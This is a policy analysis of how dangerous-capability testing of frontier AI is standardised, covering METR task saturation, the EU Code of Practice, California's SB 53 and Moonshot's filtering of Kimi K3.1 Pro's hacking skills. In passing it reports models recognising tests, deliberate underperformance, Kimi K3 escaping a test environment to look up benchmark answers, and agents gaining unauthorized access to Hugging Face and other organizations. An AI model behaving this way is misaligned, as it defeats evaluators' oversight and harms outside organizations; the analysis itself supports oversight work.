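The network's document covers only a small part of what a dangerous capability assessment involves. It excludes agentic tests, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps. Nearly all the important hacking evidence on Astra came from such tests, including the browser attack and AISI's simulated networks. The network says many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers evaluators to guidance from METR and others on matters such as scaffolding. Its members plan further best practices, particularly for agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

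Human uplift studies, which compare people with and without a model's help, are also out of scope, though they are the most direct way to find out whether a novice could make a biological weapon with AI help.

The network's guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it sets no pass criterion. A developer could follow every recommendation and still decide for itself what the score meant. NIST's draft goes a little further, with a section on analyzing and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft should also cover reliability, or whether an agent performs consistently across runs. Reliability matters most for attackers who get only one chance.

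### Tests that models outgrow

Any prescribed task set stops being useful once models saturate it, and this is happening sooner. METR's time horizon measurements are a good example because METR has kept trying to extend them. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a skilled human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The extra tasks helped, but the margin of error for the strongest models remained very wide.

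Just over a month later, the new collection was nearly saturated. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If a standard had set a threshold at 24 hours, that result could not have shown whether the model was above or below it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added far longer and more open-ended tasks.

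Newsroom America reports that in METR's original data the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, a test would last about a year if its longest tasks were eight times as long as those today's best model can complete. A test meant to last five years would need tasks about 33,000 times as long. A standards body can't write such a test, so it has to keep replacing the tasks, and each replacement changes what the test measures.

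Long tasks are also harder to calibrate. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January collection, and used estimates for the others. A pass mark in human hours would therefore depend heavily on those estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The rate of improvement changed by less than 10% in every variation.

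That suggests a standard could compare models with each other more safely than it could judge them against an absolute threshold. But the reanalysis tested only one source of error. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the assumptions about task difficulty, so rates of improvement are not always a safe alternative.

### From a score to real harm

Even a perfectly uniform test produces only a score. *FUSE* measures harm in rubric points and states that these are not a calibrated probability of real-world harm. A model with 60 points is probably more dangerous than one with 40, but nobody can say how many more attacks it would lead to.

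Software engineering is one of the few fields where test scores can be compared with real work. In a March 2026 study that METR's *Notes* summarizes, maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a popular test's automatic checks. The test scored every model the same way, but the scores still gave a misleading idea of how useful the work was. There is no safe way to run the equivalent comparison for biological weapons.

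Government institutes haven't agreed on how to connect test results to actual harm. One way is to use a risk model, a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to harm. Whether evaluators should use one was still an open question when the network's members met in San Diego in 2025, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A regulator could declare a pass mark that is the same for everyone, but the mark would be a policy decision about how much risk to accept rather than a measurement, and more tests would not change that.

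Some dangers have hardly any tests to standardize. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, sorted 194,955 questions from widely used public tests by the abilities and tendencies that European rules associate with serious risk. They found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. AISI, METR and others have tests for some of these abilities, but a standard assembled from popular tests would have the same gap.

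Automatic grading makes the gap harder to close. The network warns that it pushes testers toward whatever machines can score. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. A common standard can't use a model to judge such work unless the model grades it well.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and evaluators cannot reliably detect this when a model does not mention it.

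| Part of the test | How far a standard can fix it | What it could require | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring criteria and graders | Well | The same rubric and judge, with human checks | Answers that only experts can grade |
| Combining attempts and stating uncertainty | Well | One formula for every developer | Which formula suits which attacker |
| Attempts and token budget | Well, as a minimum | A number, or a rule for when to stop | How often to raise the minimum |
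| Separate tuning and final tasks | Well | No overlap, with a record of every change | Enough tasks for a precise score |
| Refusals | Well for developers, partly for outside evaluators | A version that almost never refuses | Access for outsiders |
| Task set | Partly | The same hidden tasks, replaced regularly | Saturation and quality checks |
| Assumed attacker | Partly | Money, time and tools | Skill |
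| Further training | Partly | Computing power and practice problems | Unequal benefit and security |
| Prompts and scaffolding | Partly | Basic techniques and disclosure | The craft of getting the best from one model |
| Pass mark | Hardly, except by decree | A line agreed before testing | How a score relates to real harm |
| Dangers without good tests | Hardly | A duty to report the gap | Nearly everything else |
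| Recognition of tests by models | Hardly | A report of any visible signs | Recognition that leaves no sign |

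## What do present laws and standards fix, and what do they leave to developers?

Two sets of binding rules now apply to dangerous capability assessments. The European Union requires developers of the most advanced models to test them thoroughly, and a regulator can check that they do. California requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Under both, the company still chooses its own test tasks and pass criterion. The EU also sets a minimum for how thorough the testing must be, but defines it with the phrase "state of the art" rather than a number.

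### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly those of large-scale harm. Detailed instructions are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

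The Code fixes the threats more firmly than anything else. Every signatory must assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model, including through self-improvement
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of deception or persuasion against large populations or powerful decision-makers

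Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond those listed. The list constrains companies, since it includes manipulation, which is not one of the three areas in which OpenAI rates its models under its own framework. But each company writes its own scenarios for how a threat could lead to harm, including who the attacker is. A company that imagines amateurs working alone has to elicit less capability from its model in testing than one that imagines a well-funded team.

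Under the Code, the company chooses test methods that fit the model and the risk. The Code's examples range from sets of questions to studies with human participants, but it names no specific tasks. The company must include some open-ended testing, to find abilities that nobody thought to test for. The results must also be valid outside the test, which rules out tasks unrelated to a real attack. The company still has a lot of choice, since all of Irregular's groups of hacking tasks would qualify, and Astra's scores varied widely across them.

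The rule on elicitation is stricter. Appendix 3 requires techniques that are at least state of the art and minimize both under-elicitation and the risk of a model deliberately underperforming. The company must at least match what the attackers in its scenarios could get out of the model, and must match the tools and scaffolding that customers are likely to use. The appendix lists computing power, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, further training and prompts as things a tester can adjust, but sets no level for any of them.

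Because the requirement rises as methods improve, it avoids the main weakness of a fixed number. If a company tested a model's hacking ability in autumn 2026 with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a regulator would have strong grounds to call the cap outdated. It would have barely lowered the result a year earlier, but AISI has since shown that newer models make good use of much larger budgets, which are still cheap. In this respect the Code resembles a rule that every developer must match the strongest published method.

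The rule has two weak points. First, a company may use a less advanced method if that method can "conclusively" rule out the risk, and the company itself initially judges whether it does. Second, where the Code asks only for "appropriate" measures, such as an appropriate safety margin, a company can rely on best practice, which the glossary defines by what the developers of these models accept. If they all left a thin margin, that could become best practice.

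Outsiders cannot easily tell how companies interpret the elicitation rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported with the text of Appendix 3. It recorded practices such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 scores in some weapons tests. Both are sensible, but the appendix does not require them, so a company that reported a single attempt under a fixed limit could also argue that it complied.

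The Code comes closest to giving numbers on staff and time. Testers should have relevant experience, such as a PhD or three years of work in the field. They should also have a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers to fix bugs or refusals that would lower the score. For most risks and methods, the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period. SecureBio's 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra included only 15 weekdays. That does not prove a breach, because the 20 days are an example rather than a minimum and include time to design and debug tests, which an evaluator with finished tests can skip.

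Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is no more dangerous than an earlier safe one, or the company searched early (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and found nobody qualified. The company picks the evaluators and must explain its choice to the regulator.

### Who decides that a model has passed

Under the Code, the company sets its own pass criterion. For each of the four threats, it must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. The requirement that tiers be measurable could make some existing thresholds hard to defend, such as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, which refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number. But the Code does not specify what to measure or where to draw the line. Two companies could give their models the same test, with one drawing the line at 50% and the other at 80%, and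 both would comply if they could justify their figures.

At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. If a model reaches the top tier, the company must therefore define a new one, which it can set as far beyond the model as it can justify. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, which gives the regulator some warning.

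The Code requires a company to add a safety margin before comparing a model with the company's tiers. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and improvements after the test. This rule is useful because most known elicitation errors made models look weaker than they were. Under it, a model that scores 45% against a threshold of 50% should arguably not count as safe. But the Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so a company that wanted to release the model could choose four points, which would keep the score under the threshold.

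If the company judges the risks unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and assess it again. If it judges them acceptable, it may go ahead without anyone's approval. The regulator receives the full report by the day of release, but can allow a company acting in good faith to send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The regulator therefore usually sees the evidence only around the time of release.

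The report must explain how the company elicited the model's capabilities, how it scored the answers and how the scores compare with human scores. It must also include at least five random samples from each relevant test, which a reader could use to spot a broken tool or a model that kept running out of tokens. The public gets only a summary of it, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

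Several rules limit how a company can use timing to its advantage. It must fully assess a model before releasing it, and again before deliberately changing it in a way that undermines the case for its safety. It must also update reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Better testing methods or an increase in the computing power available to the model can also require an update. AISI's findings on larger token budgets seem to meet this condition, although no public document shows that a company updated a report because of them. During training, companies choose when to run lighter tests, which don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3.

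The Code excuses a company from some of this work if its new model is at least as safe as a similar "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the reference on suitable light benchmarks, and the company must have no other reason to think it more dangerous. A model that was already on the market when the Code came out can serve as the reference even if it never went through the full assessment. The company picks the benchmarks and may disregard minor increases in ability. The exemption probably matters little for the strongest new models, which usually outperform their predecessors, but it could let a series of small updates avoid outside testing.

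### European enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. Its AI Office can now demand information, request access to a model to run its own tests, require safeguards, and have a model restricted or recalled. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and uses its formal powers when these are not enough.

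The EU's AI Office has few people to examine the details of tests. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office, and Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate supports its work on model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

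The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about Article 55, the part of the Act that covers systemic risk. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models under "standardised protocols", but the Code contains no such protocol for any of its four threats. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access to the models, what companies do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. She did not mention elicitation effort or thresholds.

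The first real dispute is about models that escaped from tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic because one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

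Constantin reports that lawyers argue the Act's exemption for research puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the office could still judge the finished assessment of a model on sale in Europe, but it would have much less say over how a company tests a model that it has not released or uses only for its own research. The Code covers the period before release, but it is voluntary, so a company could fall back on the narrower reading of the Act in a serious dispute.

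*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, how these had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments. It also describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups, joined by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results. Their description of the Code seems right to me, because a regulator that receives scores and five samples can spot a careless test more easily than a cleverly chosen one.

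Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, generally have more time to comply, until August 2, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### California and the states that followed

In September 2025 California enacted *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Because the model threshold is based on computation rather than ability, a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computation could release it without the report the law otherwise requires.

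The law defines the harm it is concerned with. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That line is far lower than the one OpenAI draws for severe harm in its own framework. But only three kinds of conduct by a model count:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
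- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The second item leaves a large gap. If a human hacker closely directs a model during an attack, the model is not acting without human oversight, so the law does not require a company to set a threshold for that kind of help. Developers' frameworks generally cover it anyway.

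SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. One is how it defines and assesses the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", wording that leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer. Another is how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If NIST or the international network of AI institutes adopted stricter guidance, developers would have to describe how they used it, but a developer could comply by describing very limited use.

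California's law requires a large developer to publish, by the time it releases a new model, a summary of its risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer does not have to report how many attempts it allowed, how large the token budget was or whether it removed the model's safeguards. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. California's law is clearer on internal use than the European one, whose research exemption has led to dispute.

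California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets the state fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, but only the attorney general can sue. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A developer that runs one attempt per task has broken the law if its framework promised ten, but probably not if it promised only "appropriate" elicitation. A company can also raise a threshold if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

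A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The rule would apply to a company that invented a score, but probably not to one that tested lightly and reported the result accurately.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 1, 2027, and sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that they fail to file one or to correct false information. That penalty might get the statements filed on time, but it is tiny compared with the cost of a delayed release. Like California's law, both let each company design its own framework, so they add penalties and more people reading the disclosures, but not a common test.

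### Why some governments prefer not to prescribe

California chose this approach deliberately. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and then convened experts to advise on a replacement. The California Assembly analysis describes SB 53, which followed their report, as taking a "very light-touch approach" centered on transparency. In its SB 53 findings, the legislature calls for policy that can "leverage industry expertise" while protecting consumers and not burdening smaller companies.

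*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives the fullest defense of this approach. (Marta Ziosi, a co-author, was also a vice-chair of one of the groups behind the European Code.) Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they regulate too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. That evidence can inform stricter rules later.

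The UK is also reluctant to make testing compulsory. AISI, whose tests of Astra and other models are some of the strongest evidence in this field, said in October 2026 that it did not seek to mandate requirements. AISI's work gives some support to that caution, since it could not write rules for all of elicitation even for its own staff.

The argument from expertise is much weaker for token budgets and numbers of attempts. AISI has published how results change with the token budget and what the extra tokens cost, so a regulator can now set a sensible minimum without a company's private knowledge. California's legislature found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but SB 53 sets no standard format for test results. Requiring every company to state its token cap, number of attempts and pass mark would have used the companies' expertise and still made their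 tests comparable.

The other weak point is that SB 53 does not give any state body the power to run its own tests on a model, so officials mostly have to rely on what companies send them. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and they expect further laws to follow.

### The federal government and the proposals

The US government has had a voluntary testing framework since August 2026 but has not published its details, so outsiders can't tell who chooses the tasks, how hard testers push the models or what counts as a pass. The framework does not set a floor, because developers can decline to take part.

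Of the proposals, the standards body Hassabis suggests would take the most choices away from developers. He would model it on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The new body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests that bear on national security. The tests would cover hacking, biology, signs of deception, and attempts by models to get around their safeguards.

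Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Passing would become compulsory once the body's assessment protocol had proved effective. Thirty days is about 21 weekdays, close to the European example of 20 business days, but that is a maximum, so a company could presumably share its model a week before release. The proposal doesn't specify which version of the model the company would hand over or how the body would elicit its capabilities. If the body received only the version with safeguards, refusals would make the scores too low, even if the body's secret tasks were good. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough, which goes well beyond anything in the European Code.

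Amodei's November plan would make federal testing mandatory and let states add their own rules, so a company could have to take a federal test and disclose its results under state law.

The *Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, another proposal from November 2026, includes a common hazard scale. This would help because one company's "High" may now mean something different from another's. The scale would not settle the pass criterion, though, because someone would still have to decide which test scores put a model at each level. Leading developers have also discussed an industry body, but its rules would bind only its members, and the developers most likely to test lightly have the least reason to join.

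### Who makes each choice

| Choice | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet a binding law | Binding | Voluntary at first, then required |
| Threats | Four fixed, plus others the company finds | Three kinds of conduct, fixed by definition | Standards body |
| Tasks | Company | Company | Standards body, at first in consultation with companies |
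| Elicitation effort | Company, but at least state of the art | Company | Not specified, presumably the standards body |
| Pass criterion | Company, with measurable tiers and a safety margin | Company | Standards body |
| Model version | Testers get the one with the fewest safeguards | Company | Not specified |
| Timing | Before release, with regular updates | Summary by the day of release | Up to 30 days before release |
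| If the model fails | Company must restrict it or add safeguards | Whatever the company's framework promises | No deployment in the United States |
| Who checks | AI Office, and evaluators the company picks | Attorney general can sue | Standards body and federal agencies |

All rules in force leave developers some choice over the task set, the elicitation effort and the pass criterion. European rules limit the choice of elicitation effort and require a company to justify its task set and pass criterion to a regulator that can fine it. California requires a company only to describe its approach and then follow it.

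The European restriction could become a real floor without new legislation. If the AI Office decided in one case that a 2.5-million-token cap on hacking tests was no longer state of the art, every other signatory would have good reason to raise its own cap. A few such decisions would come close to setting a common minimum for test budgets and attempts. But the questions the AI Office is known to have asked so far are mainly about security, access for evaluators, monitoring and incidents.

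## Where does developer discretion move when test methods are fixed?

Suppose the European AI Office, or a standards body like the one Hassabis proposes, fixed everything that happens inside a hacking test. Every developer would run the same hidden tasks, with ten attempts per task and 50 million tokens per attempt, and apply the same scoring rule, so no company could get a low score by testing lightly.

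With test methods fixed, the developer would still control what happens before and after the test. It would train the model, choose which version to submit, interpret the score, set the threshold, pick the safeguards, and decide how and where to release the model. A company that once relied on light testing could use any of these choices to get the same outcome. The standard works as a floor only if evading it is difficult, so one choice that is easy to exploit and hard to notice would undermine it. However, some of these choices also make the model safer, which light testing never did.

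### Changing the model before the test

A developer can lower a model's score by leaving hazardous material out of its training. A model trained on little text about exploiting software flaws, and given no practice at it, will usually do worse on a hacking test however hard testers try to elicit the skill. Elicitation brings out abilities a model already has, so a strict rule on elicitation does not affect this choice.

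Developers are tempted to train on tasks similar to those in ordinary benchmarks, because a high score helps sell the product. In a dangerous capability test a high score counts against them, so they are tempted to keep anything that resembles the test out of training. If a developer removes only that narrow material, the score falls while the wider skill remains.

Safeguard tests are different because the developer wants a high score. A model trained on requests like those in the test will refuse them but may still answer other kinds of dangerous requests. No documented case from 2025 or 2026 shows a developer training a model this way to pass a required test. Outsiders could hardly detect it, since companies keep their training data secret. Hidden tasks make both kinds of tailoring harder, although developers can infer a lot about a test's contents from even a general description.

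### Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score

The best-documented case of removing hazardous material comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

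*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the fullest account of the case, reports that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as this extra training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data from an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

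Moonshot then measured the effect on a test of its own, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defenses switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing, and it has three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds the scores of the older Kimi K3 and of a rival open model:

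| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered K3's score by 9.5 points, canceling about a sixth of the 57 points that the extra training had added.

Even that may overstate the effect. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of 21. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal. A model that solves 17 of 21 tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 92%, a range that includes the unfiltered version's score. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, and would still be a plausible explanation if the test had 42 tasks. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 between K3 and K3.1 Pro is far too large to be luck.

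Moonshot publicly explained the removal, saying it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). According to Maier, the company also says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been available for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, but the released version did not.

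Moonshot's openness counts in its favor. It could have published only the 81%, and nobody outside the company would have known about the 90.5%. It also had other reasons to hold back. A week before the release, China had proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. In August, K3 had escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, which drew scrutiny. A company in that position might trim a model's hacking skills to protect the public, to avoid trouble with regulators, or both.

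### Telling a safer model from a lower score

If the threshold on Moonshot's test were 85%, the unfiltered model would exceed it, and the company would have to add strong safeguards or keep the weights private. But the released model would score below the threshold, so the company could publish its weights without doing anything more.

In that situation the removal would make the model slightly less dangerous while also bringing it under the threshold. The public would then lose the safeguards that the threshold was supposed to trigger, which might have reduced the risk much more. The removal should therefore be judged by whether it lowers the risk by about as much as the safeguards would have, because a developer could too easily show that it lowers the risk at all.

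The easiest evidence for an evaluator to get is results on other tests of the same skill. If filtering weakened the model's hacking in general, the filtered version should do worse on all of them. If it does worse only on the developer's own test, filtering probably removed something specific to that test.

Outside testers already have baselines for K3. In tests by NIST's testing center and the UK's AISI, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench with partial credit but achieved a complete takeover on none of the 41 browser flaws. On Moonshot's test, which gives credit only for takeovers, K3 succeeded on a third of the tasks. Moonshot's tasks must therefore be easier than the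 browser flaws, or come with more help, so a score of 81% on them is weak evidence of how K3.1 Pro would do against a browser. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers three more sets of tasks, from narrow technical problems to open-ended searches for flaws in real targets.

Anyone with the weights can run K3.1 Pro on these tests, but only Moonshot has the unfiltered version. An outside evaluator could measure how dangerous the released model is, but would need Moonshot's help to measure how much the filtering reduced that danger.

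Giving both versions more attempts and more information would also help to separate the two explanations. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Moonshot's two scores would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% on a single attempt. Both versions would then solve more than 99% of the tasks within ten attempts, and the filtering would only delay a patient attacker slightly. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so such a test would be informative. If the unfiltered version solved some tasks that the filtered version never did, even after many attempts and with technical manuals to read, that would be good evidence of a lost skill.

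Retraining is the most important check for an open-weight model, because attackers can retrain it too. An evaluator could give the filtered and unfiltered versions the same modest amount of hacking practice and measure how quickly the filtered one catches up. If it catches up quickly, its lower score means little, since a serious attacker would retrain it before using it. Filtering protects the public better in a closed model, which outsiders usually can't retrain unless they steal it. Even in an open model, missing knowledge may be a longer-lasting safeguard than trained refusals, because retraining can remove the refusals while leaving the skill intact.

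Finally, the developer's records could show what the removal was for, though outsiders would need access to them. A company that decided in advance what to remove and accepted whatever score resulted was probably trying to make the model safer, while one that removed a little at a time, tested after each step and stopped just below the threshold was probably trying to pass.

The published evidence on K3.1 Pro is consistent with a sincere safety measure that had a small effect. Moonshot's principle sets no threshold that the company would need to stay under, and the company disclosed the comparison voluntarily. But the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

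The limited effect also makes technical sense. Much of what a model needs for hacking is ordinary coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Removing enough material to make a model a poor hacker might also make it a poor programmer, which limits how much most companies would be willing to remove.

### Which version the test covers

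A common test covers only the versions of a model that are submitted, so a developer can still choose which version is tested. Versions can differ a lot, as SecureBio found when it tested the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI then replaced. A company could submit a weaker version and then release a stronger one or use it internally. No public evidence shows that a developer has done this on purpose, but outsiders would struggle to detect it in a closed model without a reliable way to confirm that the tested and released versions are the same.

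Testing with safeguards on or off affects some companies' results more than others'. In the comparison with K3, the government testers turned off the closed American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. That was sensible for measuring ability. NIST found that K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks, so switching them on would have changed its results less. If a standard left this setting to developers, a company with good filters could report a very low score for a very capable model. A careful reader would notice if the developer had to state the setting. The low score would correctly describe what an ordinary customer could get from the model, but not what someone who stole it or an insider with unfiltered access could.

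The timing of tests also matters, especially for open-weight models. AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as two other open models, but only after Moonshot had published the weights. A test at that stage can warn defenders but can't change the decision to release. Even with a common test, the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the results. The government testers could run only some of their tests, so their overall estimate of its hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone and had a wide margin of error. Outsiders can usually see when a test took place, so a change in timing is one of the easier moves to notice. Testing later does nothing to reduce the risk, although delaying the release until after the test would.

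### When an update counts as a new model

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3, but the score on the company's test rose from 33.3% to 81.0% about three months after K3's release. A rule that required a full test only for new base models would have missed that change.

Judged by any hacking test, K3.1 Pro would presumably not qualify for the European Code's exemption for models no better than a safe predecessor. But the company chooses the benchmarks, and a large improvement in hacking might hardly show on a test of something else.

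Frequent updates also make testing in advance less reliable. Developers often look for warning signs, which are lesser abilities expected to appear before dangerous ones, and plan to act when they find them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if the gap between the warning sign and the danger is long enough for a test to fall within it. They also argue that nobody has a method for predicting how long the gap will be, or whether there will be one. If a company tests every six months and a model's score can more than double in three months, the model could go from harmless to dangerous between two tests.

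Even a company that follows its testing schedule exactly can have an untested model on the market. Outsiders can see that the company has released an update, but they can't tell how much the update has changed the model's dangerous abilities until somebody runs the tests.

### Models that never leave the company

A rule that applies at release does not cover a model that the developer only uses internally. Companies usually use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting on such use. It defines internal use as the use of unreleased models, or of released models with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than customers get. A developer could therefore test the public version of a model thoroughly while its staff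 used a more dangerous version.

Companies have strong commercial reasons to use AI internally, because AI that speeds up AI research is valuable to its owner even if no customer uses it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the public should care about internal use even if every released system is safe, since internal models affect how soon the next models arrive and what they can do. It also finds that an unclear boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" could let companies avoid obligations entirely. Lawyers have already made a related argument about Europe's AI Act in the dispute over models that escaped from tests.

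*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reviewed existing legal frameworks and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. Regulators could therefore read existing rules broadly enough to cover many internal models, although companies would probably challenge that interpretation.

Reporting has improved since then. California's law, New York's law and the European Code all address risks from internal use in some way, and the reporting format is meant to satisfy all three. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still describes outside oversight as limited. It recommends that companies disclose a model's capabilities, how staff use it, what safety measures apply and who is responsible. Some of this would have to go to regulators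 privately because disclosure has its own risks.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows that internal models can cause harm outside the company. A rule that applied only when OpenAI released a product would have come too late to prevent it.

Keeping a model inside the company reduces some risks. Criminals and terrorists can't use a model they can't reach, so the reduction is large for biological weapons unless someone steals the model or an employee misuses it. The reduction is much smaller for automated AI research or a model that escapes human control, because both can happen without a release. Internal use is also among the hardest choices for outsiders to see, because a company that submits a model for testing late, or never, publishes no test report for anyone to question.

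### What the score means

After the test, someone has to decide whether the score means the model is dangerous. The developer can argue that the test is easier than the real threat, that the model lacks some other skill an attacker would need, or that a different result matters more. These arguments are often correct, since a high score on a rule-out test does not show that the danger is real. A developer with a high-scoring model can therefore nearly always find a respectable reason to doubt that it is dangerous.

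A fixed test limits only one kind of safety argument. According to Stelling and colleagues, a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, can rest on any of three claims:

- the model lacks the ability to cause the harm
- safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model has the ability
- the model is unlikely to try

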